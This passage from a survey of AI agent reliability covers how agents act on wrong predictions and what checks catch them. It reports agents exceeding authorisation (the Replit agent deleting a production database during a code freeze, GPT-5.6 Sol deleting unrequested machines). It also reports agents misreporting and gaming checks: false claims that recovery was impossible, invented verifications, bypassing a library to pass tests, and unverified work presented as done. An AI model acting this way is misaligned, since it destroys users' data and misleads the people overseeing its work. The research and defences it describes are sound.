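OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a test of accidental data loss. Testers insert user changes into the model's workspace and check whether the model completes its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also counts finishing the task. The result is weak evidence about the Codex failure, in which the model directed a deletion at the wrong folder. OpenAI had stopped relying on the extra cautious prompts it used with earlier models because it had trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them.

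### Replit and a false report that recovery was impossible

An agent can also wrongly predict that an action will fail. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

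The agent had stated the outcome of a recovery step that nobody had run. A user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there, or kept working and made the data harder to recover. A warning that data is gone therefore needs checking as much as a report of success does.

WinBuzzer reports that the Replit agent also created fake data and made false claims about its tests. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised better safeguards. Lemkin recovered the production data, but the AI Incident Database's title for the case still refers to its loss.

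### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The three incidents show that agents' mistakes can destroy or endanger real data, and that the damage depends heavily on permissions and backups. They don't provide a failure rate, because there is no count of trouble-free sessions. Sottiaux described the Codex deletions as extremely rare, but his statement doesn't include the number of sessions run in full-access mode.

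Public reports are also a poor sample of failures. Shumer and Lemkin had large audiences, and a deleted database is more newsworthy than a few wasted hours. Many companies would keep the loss of a database private. Incident databases share this bias because they rely on news coverage. The OECD's monitor draws its cases from news outlets, and the AI Incident Database's entry on Gemini CLI is based on a single news report, by WinBuzzer.

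Most complaints concern smaller failures. In *When I build an app, gemini constantly lies to me*, a user of Google's developer forum writes that many times a day Gemini reports updating files it hasn't changed, and makes the change only after the user objects. Without the record of tool calls, readers can't tell whether the model invented the update or called an editing tool that failed silently.

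*GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool* reports that, in the developers' own harness, GPT-5.5 asked the web-crawling tool to open `cd /workspace && pwd`, a shell command rather than a web address. The model then insisted that it had called the command-line tool and that the harness had misrouted the request. The developers' investigation indicated that the harness had run exactly what the model requested. They had not tested other OpenAI models in the same harness, so they couldn't tell whether the fault was specific to GPT-5.5.

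An agent can also treat missing output as a sign of failure. A developer in the thread on frontpage described Claude Sonnet running tests in a code editor that often did not return the terminal's output to the agent. The tests had passed, but the agent treated them as failed and rewrote working code in simpler forms until it received a result. This wasted time and tokens but lost no data.

Another developer's agent, also running Claude, tried to remove one unused function but deleted the whole file. It noticed the mistake and ran a command to undo the last recorded change. This worked only because its instructions required it to save a version after every command. Gupta lost his files after a similar mistake because he had no saved version to restore.

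### Evaluators' findings before and after release

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, an early study of invented actions. It tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code and defended the claim when challenged. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that one cause might be that the model's earlier reasoning was removed from the conversation. A model asked how it reached an answer would then have no record of its reasoning and might make up a plausible explanation.

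OpenAI's later system cards cover related behaviour. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test of whether the model uses a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, a habit OpenAI first reported in GPT-5.1 Thinking. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was also estimating how often a new model would misreport its work in ordinary use. It took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a model label the results.

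This method predicted that the model would misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The evidence is moderate. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many behaviours at once. If it had tested 20 behaviours with no real change in any, about two would have appeared significant by chance. OpenAI also found that simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the rates in its real traffic by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

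The forecast for coding agents was worse. Using records of its own staff's work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. This category is much broader than acting on false predictions, and OpenAI says the absolute rates are low. It suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible and found that instructions to keep going could make the problem worse.

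The coding forecast relies on predicted tool results because rerunning old sessions with real tools could change real systems. OpenAI instead had a model write the tools' responses. This simulator could consult a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of real tool responses and the original session. When GPT-5.6 Sol was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's actual internal use.

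In one case from that internal use, summarized by OpenAI, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped their running processes and deleted working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. The failed search was a real observation that should have prompted the agent to ask the user, but it guessed which machines to delete instead.

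In another case, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it, and that the integral it cited had never produced the result. The result was invented, like a report of "12 passed" from tests that never ran, but in a research paper it could mislead many more people.

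Reading the model's reasoning doesn't always expose such claims in time. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised that a tool was unavailable, treated the failure as temporary and planned to disclose it, but its final message could still present unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed more of these cases with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, which more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been made.

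GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of misconduct, so false reports and unchecked assumptions may not have fallen by the same proportion.

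## Trials of execution feedback and reflection

The most direct remedy for a wrong prediction is execution feedback, in which the agent runs the action and reads the real result before deciding what to do next. If the date-fixing agent from the opening example runs the tests after its second repair, it might see "10 passed, 2 failed" instead of the "12 passed" it predicted, and it can then plan its next edit from the real result.

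The correction covers only what the tool reports. Two failed tests show that the repair is wrong, but not that the agent has just created a `tests` folder the project never had. Feedback also arrives after the action has taken effect, which is fine for a failed test that wastes only a few seconds but too late for a deleted home folder. To compare several actions by their real results, an agent therefore needs a way to undo the ones it rejects.

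### The cost of searching with real actions

On VisualWebArena, the searching agent backtracks by resetting the site and repeating its earlier steps, which quickly adds many actions. Suppose it has reached a page in four steps and wants to try three links there. It clicks the first link, then resets the site and repeats the four steps before clicking each of the other two. If the first link is the best, it has to reset, repeat the four steps and click that link again. In total, it takes 16 actions and three resets to advance one step.

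The table shows the average time and number of steps per task that Gu and colleagues measured, with GPT-4o in every agent.

| Site | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Search with real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | 68 s, 3.4 steps | 184 s, 4.1 steps | 749 s, 9.9 steps |
| Forum | 84 s, 5.1 steps | 234 s, 5.2 steps | 972 s, 13.6 steps |
| Shop | 88 s, 4.5 steps | 179 s, 4.5 steps | 786 s, 11.4 steps |

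When these times are weighted by the number of tasks on each site, WebDreamer's 14 extra successes over the reactive agent took about half an hour of additional running time each. The searching agent succeeded on six more tasks than WebDreamer, which took almost seven additional hours each, and a difference of six tasks in 233 could be chance.

Chae and colleagues report a similar ratio for WebArena, where search took 748 seconds per task and their simulating agent took 140. They took the search figures from an earlier paper, so the two agents may have run on different equipment. Choosing actions by their real outcomes raised GPT-4o's success rate by 4.2 percentage points, and choosing by predicted outcomes raised it by 3.8, though the starting rates differed. On both benchmarks, real exploration achieved slightly more than simulation but took four to five times as long.

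### Trying an action safely

A sandbox is an environment closed off from the systems that matter, such as a container holding a copy of the project. Commands run there and return real output. In the checking rule given earlier, a sandbox lowers *D*, the loss from acting on a wrong prediction, without changing *p*, the chance that a prediction is wrong. Its results may not carry over if the copy differs from the real system. For example, a script that works on ten sample customers may still fail on the full database.

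A snapshot is a saved state that the agent can return to without replaying its steps. The developer whose agent deleted a whole file recovered it by restoring a snapshot. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment, because those effects are outside the saved state.

In a dry run, a tool lists what it would do without doing it. The list is still a prediction, but it comes from the program that will do the work rather than from a language model's general knowledge of such programs. For the Cursor agent that destroyed 883 files, a list of old and new names would probably have shown that many files were about to receive the same name. The list can go out of date if something changes before the real run.

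### Predicting first, then running

Some designs combine prediction with execution. ObsSpec, the system that guesses a command's output while the command runs, keeps the agent's early work only if the guess matches the real output exactly. Montgomery and colleagues found that 30.5% of guesses did not match, and that in another 3.1% of cases the command finished before the guess was ready.

The agent's running time fell by 9.3% with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 14.2% with a 32-billion-parameter one. These savings are modest for a system that guesses right two-thirds of the time. Some predictable commands finish so quickly that running them early saves little time, and work started early competes with other runs for the same processors. However, a wrong guess wastes only some computation.

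A larger predictor had fewer mismatches (22.5% of guesses), but it took more than three times as long per guess, and the agent finished no sooner. When Montgomery and colleagues let the agent work up to eight actions ahead instead of one, running time barely changed and discarded text more than doubled. If guesses match independently, three in a row all match only 29% of the time.

Other systems predict the next tool call instead of its result. In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a small model predicts the main model's upcoming calls, and the harness runs them early. If the main model then makes the same call, the result is ready. *SPORK* (2026) uses the main model's own predictions, since it can often identify its next tool near the start of its reasoning.

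In these designs, the agent reads only real results, but the tool runs even if the agent never ends up calling it. This is harmless for a search but dangerous for a purchase. The 2025 paper therefore limits early calls to lightweight tools that don't depend on or change stored state. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) also assumes that early calls change nothing, and suggests dry runs, automatic rollback or human confirmation for tools that do make changes.

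### Running the proposals that look best

Prediction can also help decide which real experiments are worth running. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained, such as a different optimizer. Testing one proposal can take 45 hours on a high-end processor, and they estimate that testing every proposal made during a typical training run would cost over $16 million. Their method, LM2LM, instead uses GPT-6 Sol to predict each proposal's benefit from a list of past experiments, and rewards the proposing model based on that prediction.

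Rewarding the proposing model for predicted benefits risks the optimizer's curse, because the model learns to make proposals whose benefits the predictor overestimates. For example, the predictor predicted that a change to the optimizer of NanoChat, one of the model families, would help, but it made the trained model worse. When the list of experiments stayed fixed, this change's share of NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79%.

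LM2LM counters this by pausing training three times to run the proposals with the highest predicted benefit and add the measured results to the predictor's list. After the first update, the bad optimizer change fell to 8% of NanoChat proposals. With a fixed list, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end, which is worse than guessing. Updating the list kept accuracy at 61% or higher throughout training.

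The results also depended on which proposals Lin and colleagues ran. The table shows the average real improvement on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Each version used 200 real experiments.

| How the second 100 experiments were chosen | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Top-rated proposals, during training | 17.06 |
| Random proposals, during training | 10.84 |
| Random experiments, before training | 14.76 |

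Surprisingly, random updates during training did worse than no updates. Lin and colleagues suggest that random picks can miss the overrated changes or add misleading records, but ordinary variation between training runs could also partly explain the result.

For a web or coding agent, the equivalent would be to use real checks on the action it is about to choose, since overestimating that action does the most harm. Lin and colleagues tested the idea only on training experiments, not on clicks or shell commands. Running only the top-rated options also misses good options that the predictor underrates.

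### Mocks

Real feedback can mislead an agent if the test doesn't run the code that the finished program will depend on. Suppose an agent writes a program that charges customers through an outside payment service. The agent can't call the real service in a test, so it writes a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. It assumes that the service reports a successful payment as `"ok"` and has the mock return that. The test passes, but the real service returns `"paid"`, so the finished program treats every successful payment as a failure.

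In this invented example, the agent ran its test and actually observed "1 passed". But the mock was coded to return the outcome the agent had predicted, so the test only compared the prediction with itself.

Programmers use mocks to make tests fast and repeatable, and agents seem to use them more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 software projects with configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

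The gap was smaller within individual projects. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical shares were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible difference by the study's measure of effect size. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the shares were 36% and 28%. Some of the other commits may contain agents' code that people submitted under their own names, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

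Hora and Robbes identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. Their count doesn't show how many mocks misrepresent the real component, and only those mocks can mislead an agent that relies on its tests.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests that someone else wrote can also draw an agent away from the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot CLI rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The agent had to deliver a library of components that other programs could use. The 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran against a demo page, because a component does nothing until a page uses it. The researchers did nine runs each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

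In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered genuine but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. One agent considered testing its library in a browser but decided that its own small tests covered the logic, and the library failed 33 tests.

In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. It passed 221 or 222 tests in 11 of these runs. In the twelfth, it never ran the tests and passed 161. In seven of the 12 runs, however, the agent built features such as sorting or column resizing directly into the demo page, while the library's own versions were unused or missing.

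Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries and repeating the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. The same change broke 12 of the 29 in a Claude run where the demo did use the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library. In its final message, the agent still described a complete set of components and reported "222 passed", while the researchers counted 221.

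Agents with tests reproduced far more of the table's behaviour, which was what the feedback measured. The tests didn't check whether the library worked, and many agents stopped attending to that. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with tests, and Claude in two of six. When the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, Claude never bypassed the library, but GPT-5.5 did in two of three runs. The study covers a single task, so these rates may not hold for other work.

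A test can also pass for a reason its author didn't intend. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, studied 118 attempts by two small open-weight models to repair Python projects. One bug was in Django's output wrapper, an object that passes text on to another output stream. Calling the wrapper's `flush()` should make the stream send any waiting text at once, but it had no effect. Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush()` broken and made every `write()` flush the stream instead. The official test runs these steps:

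```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The underlying stream in this test is a mock that records whether anything has flushed it. The first `write()` had already flushed it, so the test passed even though `flush()` still did nothing. When Gao cleared the mock's record just before the call to `flush()`, the patch failed the test. The patch also broke previously working output streams that support writing but not flushing.

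An agent's edit can even prevent the tests from starting. In another Django repair, Devstral Small 2 edited the function `call_command` to use a name it had not imported. The test runner uses the same function, so it crashed before running either of the requested tests. The agent still reported the bug as fixed.

Gao also gave models the records of checks and asked for a verdict on each one. All 122 returned verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated the facts and 11 others claimed more than the record supported. A user who sees only the verdict would miss these errors. Gao chose the bugs and checks for close study, so the results show how a passing check can mislead but not how often this happens.

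### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Even accurate feedback leaves the agent to work out what went wrong. In a reflection loop, the model criticises its earlier attempt in writing and tries again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced a version for agents that works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, with any stored lessons in its prompt.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or a language model.
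3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The harness stores this account, usually keeping only the last one to three, then resets the environment and returns to step 1.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, then went to desk 2, which had no lamp. It nevertheless wrote that it had found one there, tried twice to use it and failed. In its reflection, the agent wrongly blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, but it also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. That fact was more useful than the diagnosis. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

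With up to 12 rounds of reflection, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. A ReAct agent that could retry without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The agent often failed because it believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, and reflection removed almost all such cases. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, reflection produced no useful lessons, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts.

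They also separately measured the effects of reflecting and of running tests, using GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems. The agent wrote its own tests.

| Runs its own tests | Writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without test results, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some correct solutions. Test results without reflection didn't help either. The differences were only four problems in each direction, but they suggest that reflection needs real feedback.

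The feedback also has to be accurate. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, programs that passed all of the agent's own tests were wrong only 1.4% of the time, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong. The agent stopped too early on those, and its score fell from 80% to 77%.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) used no environment. The same model answers a request, writes feedback on its answer, and then uses the request, answer and feedback to write a new answer. It can repeat this several times. On seven tasks ranging from dialogue to mathematics, the refined answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than answers written in one go.

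### Self-correction without outside feedback

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged such gains for reasoning tasks in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model had no outside help.

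| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews without help | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

A simple calculation shows why review can do harm. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right at first, *b* the share of right answers that the review spoils, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is *A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*c*, which is higher than before only if

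*c*/*b* > *A*/(1 − *A*).

If a model is right 60% of the time, revising its answers raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, the ratio has to exceed 21. Stopping revision once an answer is correct prevents right answers from being spoiled, so accuracy can't fall, but this requires already having the correct answers, which makes the model unnecessary.

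Huang and colleagues also traced part of Self-Refine's improvement to weak first prompts. Madaan and colleagues had reported that Self-Refine raised scores from 44% to 67% on a writing task with required content. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%.

These experiments used models from 2023, and newer ones are better at noticing their own mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of open-weight models. The models often corrected these errors as they continued, even without special training in long reasoning. A separate review adds little, perhaps because newer models already correct themselves as they work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*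 (2025) found that it brought only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3 and required extra computation. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the type of task.

Researchers can also train agents to repair faulty tool calls. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) creates training examples by breaking correct calls, for instance by swapping their order or choosing the wrong tool. Its test set contains only broken calls, so it can measure *c*, the rate of repair, but not how often the agent would spoil a correct call.

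### Reflecting on simulated or faulty feedback

When an agent can't safely run an action, it could reflect on a predicted outcome instead. Chae and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on WebArena's map site. The agent proposed an action, read the world model's prediction of the result and revised the action if the predicted result looked poor. Its success rate rose from 11.6% to 13.4%, probably a difference of two tasks. Predicting the outcomes of several actions and choosing the best one gave a success rate of 22.3%.

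One likely reason is that the agent has no prediction for its revised action. It learns that its first idea looks bad, but it has no evidence that the replacement is better. In the choosing method, every candidate has a predicted outcome and a score. That method also benefits from having several candidates, so the gap doesn't measure the value of reflection alone.

When tools are faulty, a failed step may not be the agent's mistake. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) compared ReAct and Reflexion agents on 20 tasks such as booking flights and processing returns. In half of the runs, roughly one tool call in six failed or returned faulty data. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10.0%.

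Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler approach to retrying explains the difference. This makes sense for a temporary fault such as a timeout, where the agent has no mistake to diagnose and only needs to resend the request. But there were so few faults that the difference in recovery could easily be chance. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were also old by 2026.

Training an agent to reflect may work better than prompting it to. In *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a prompted Reflexion agent with eight billion parameters averaged 13.7% across two benchmarks with unreliable tools or confusing users, while an agent of the same size trained to reflect with reinforcement learning averaged 29.1%. Much of this gap has little to do with faults. On one benchmark, the trained agent already scored 62.1% when everything worked, compared with 34.5% for the prompted agent. With unreliable tools, the trained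 agent kept 62% of its original score and the prompted agent kept 50%. Another trained agent, NoisyAgent, averaged 25.9% across both benchmarks, so learning to reflect may add only a few points beyond what other training provides.

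## Trials of checks before and after an action

A check compares an assumption with the environment, and some checks can run before the agent changes anything. For example, a harness can confirm that a file exists before a command tries to read it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how timing limits what a check can do. Checking a whole plan in advance can stop harm before it starts, but only if the plan is complete. Checking each action just before it runs suits agents that decide step by step, but it can't cover actions they haven't chosen yet. Checking the record after the task ends can't prevent harm during that task.

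### One import through StateMirror

StateMirror, the detector that Shan and colleagues built after their audit of recorded runs, inspects each tool call before the harness runs it. Suppose a coding agent proposes a script with this line:

```
from dvc import DVC
```

StateMirror parses the script without running it and extracts two preconditions:

- `importable(dvc)`: a package called `dvc` is available
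- `symbol_defined(dvc, DVC)`: the package provides something called `DVC`

StateMirror then tests both preconditions against the project's current files. The package exists, so the first precondition holds. But the package's `__init__.py` file neither defines nor imports `DVC`, so the second is false. StateMirror returns a warning that names the false precondition, so the agent can correct the import without first running the script and getting an error.

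Similar checks cover file paths, installed programs, named tests and tool arguments. StateMirror uses no language model. If it can't determine whether a precondition holds, it lets the call through.

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls from failed runs by four coding agents. Human reviewers had judged 1,401 of these calls faulty. StateMirror flagged 1,075 calls and was right about 1,011, a precision of 0.940. It found 72.2% of the faulty calls (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.817. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. Three language models judging the same calls had F1 scores between 0.565 and 0.604, with median times of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds.

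These F1 scores are hard to apply to ordinary work because more than half of the test calls were faulty. A method that flagged every call with an extractable precondition, without looking at the project, scored 0.728 and beat all three language models. Live use gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. Across 3,829 calls in 385 tasks, StateMirror issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls failed when the harness ran them.

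In a controlled test, agents corrected 95 of 100 faulty calls after reading the warning, but seven of the corrections contained a new false assumption.

### Time saved without more tasks solved

To measure the effect on whole tasks, Shan and colleagues took 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a faulty call. They replayed each run up to that call, then let the agent continue with blocking switched on. Compared with the original runs, average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way.

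Blocking therefore maintained the success rate but did not raise it. This is unsurprising, because most of the blocked calls would have produced an error message, and agents often recover from those. Blocking saved time only in the affected runs, so the average saving across all 475 runs in the trial was about 19 seconds.

In the accuracy test, StateMirror missed 390 faulty calls. In nearly three-quarters of these, it failed to extract the precondition or to reconstruct the file involved. A precondition might be hidden, for example, in a command's options or in an argument to a library function. StateMirror found only 53% of the faulty calls in successful runs, mainly because more of those errors depended on values or files that exist only while a program runs. Most of its 64 false alarms involved files that the command or an earlier step would create, text that merely looked like a path,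 or temporary conditions missing from the reconstructed project.

A more basic limit is that StateMirror can't check whether existing code does what the agent believes it does, so it would have missed the false claim about the Redis `validate` method.

StateMirror can catch some errors that would otherwise be silent. StateMirror checks whether the parent folder exists before an agent creates a file, so it might have flagged the date-fixing agent's missing `tests` folder.

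### Checks on commands, edits and permissions

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a simpler checker on 9,930 shell commands, four-fifths of them deliberately broken. The checker runs the shell's own syntax test, checks that the program exists and compares each option with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the broken commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm came from the option check, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help text. The syntax and program checks caught every error of the kinds they test for, which made up half of all the errors only because Althoubi planted four kinds in equal numbers.

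A 10% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when most commands are valid. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands are broken, the checker would flag about 19 of them along with 98 valid commands, so about five out of six warnings would be false. Althoubi's proposed design blocks commands that have syntax errors or call missing programs, but only issues a warning when an option may be invalid.

The format of an edit can also include a check. An agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 assumes that those lines haven't moved since it last read the file. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made such edits silently corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quote the text to be replaced failed visibly when the text no longer matched. They never changed the wrong text as long as the editing program required an exact match and refused ambiguous matches.

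With strict matching, only 17.6% of these edits succeeded after the file had changed. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7% but put the remaining 2.3% in the wrong place. Of the edits with several separate parts, 39% went wrong without producing an error.

A harness can also enforce a rule that the agent might forget. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that blocks any tool that changes data until a required verification step has succeeded. With the gate, none of the 467 data-changing calls ran before this step had succeeded, compared with 4.3% without it. The agent completed 49.0% of tasks with the gate and 46.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with StateMirror, the check prevented a specific error without clearly improving overall success.

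When an agent works through a screen, a program often can't test a precondition directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) therefore uses a model that can read images to judge whether each state-changing action should run now. The harness blocks the action if the model's probability of "no", *p*, reaches a chosen threshold. If blocking a good action costs *B* and running a bad one costs *D*, the harness should block when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or

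*p* > *B*/(*B* + *D*).

If wrongly blocking a purchase wastes $2 of someone's time and making a wrong purchase loses $400, the check should block any purchase with more than about a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Few models are likely to estimate probabilities that accurately without adjustment, so the threshold has to be set using examples with known answers.

### Comparing two predictions

Song and Cai's system, Hybrid-WM, compares the agent's prediction with that of a small neural network. The network learns from the true results of actions in environments of linked items, such as subtasks that depend on one another, and predicts what each available action would change. The agent reads these predictions, chooses an action and writes down the state it expects.

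Let *A* be the set of items that the agent expects to change and *B* the set that the network predicts will change. Their agreement is

*C* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If both sets are empty, *C* is 1.

In one example, the agent plans to do subtask 3 and expects subtasks 3 and 7 to be complete afterwards. The network predicts a change only in subtask 3, so *A* is {3, 7}, *B* is {3} and *C* is 1/2. Hybrid-WM returns feedback that subtask 7 still depends on the unfinished subtask 4, and prompts the agent to revise its prediction or its action. When agreement is higher, the agent can keep its choice, though a moderate score raises the action's estimated risk.

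This measure compares which items change but not how they change. If the agent expects subtask 3 to succeed and the network predicts that it will fail, both sets are {3} and *C* is 1, so the measure misses the disagreement that matters most to an agent deciding whether to act. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The agent has already read the network's predictions, and its prompt discourages it from contradicting them without a reason, so it may copy the network's mistakes.

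In a simulation, Hybrid-WM succeeded on 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only replanned after each real result. Song and Cai used a program that drew the agent's choices and mistakes at random instead of querying a language model. They set the error rates from five real runs of GPT-4o-mini on one of the four types of task, then scaled them for the other three. The 17-point gain is therefore a forecast that assumes real agents behave like the simulated one. Without the revision step, simulated success was 76% to 77%, so more than half of the gain came from showing the agent the network's predictions before it chose.

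Small trials with GPT-4o-mini itself were less encouraging. In the live test already described, which used the same four types of task, the agent completed every task even without Hybrid-WM. In a separate test of following links in a database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2% with Hybrid-WM, but token use rose by 75%.

Song and Cai also derive the effect of revision on prediction errors. If a share *α* of wrong predictions triggers a revision and the revision fixes a share *β* of those, an error rate *e* falls to

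*e*(1 − *αβ*).

If *α* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.8, the error rate falls by 56%. The derivation assumes that revision never makes a correct prediction wrong. In the self-correction experiments, models that reviewed their own answers often changed correct ones to wrong ones, although they lacked the second opinion that Hybrid-WM gives the agent.

### Checking for an effect before trying again

After an action, the agent may not know whether it worked. Suppose it requests a welcome email for a customer and the connection times out. The server may have sent the email and lost the reply, or may never have received the request. These two situations look identical to the agent but require opposite actions, so no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice, as Wang (2026) points out in *Callability Is Not Operability*.

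The harness can check the server's records to determine what happened. It can also make a retry safe by attaching an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server detect and ignore a repeated request.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program that combines both methods. After an unclear reply, the program checks for the intended effect and repeats the call only if the effect is missing. The check has to cover the whole effect, because a partly written row would pass a simple existence check. For an invoice, it confirms that the row exists and that its number and amount are correct.

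An agent attempted each of two simulated tasks 25 times with the program and 25 times without it. When faults were frequent, the share of runs with duplicated actions fell from 72% without the program to 20% with it on a task that included sending a welcome message, and success rose from 64% to 100%. On an invoice task, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20%, but success rose only from 96% to 100%.

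Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues prompted the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. They also wrote each check by hand, which would take much more work for an agent with hundreds of tools.

In Wang's tests on models from three families, checks on results reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points overall, though the benefit varied greatly between models.

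### Checking the final answer

The last chance to catch an invented result is before the answer reaches the user. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that tests the final answer as follows:

1. A program extracts the main values from the answer. If it finds none, it prompts the agent to restate the result.
2. If the answer is a total, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
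3. Otherwise, the program looks for the values in the tools' output and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
4. A language model checks whether the remaining answers address the question the user asked.

The recalculation comes before the search because a correct total may not appear in any single tool's output. After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once.

The monitor also includes a supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which follows the run after an error appears and can advise the agent up to five times. The table compares Kaynar and colleagues' baseline of 2,100 runs with faulty tools to runs with the monitor on the same tasks and faults.

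| Outcome | No monitor | Full monitor | Without step 4 |
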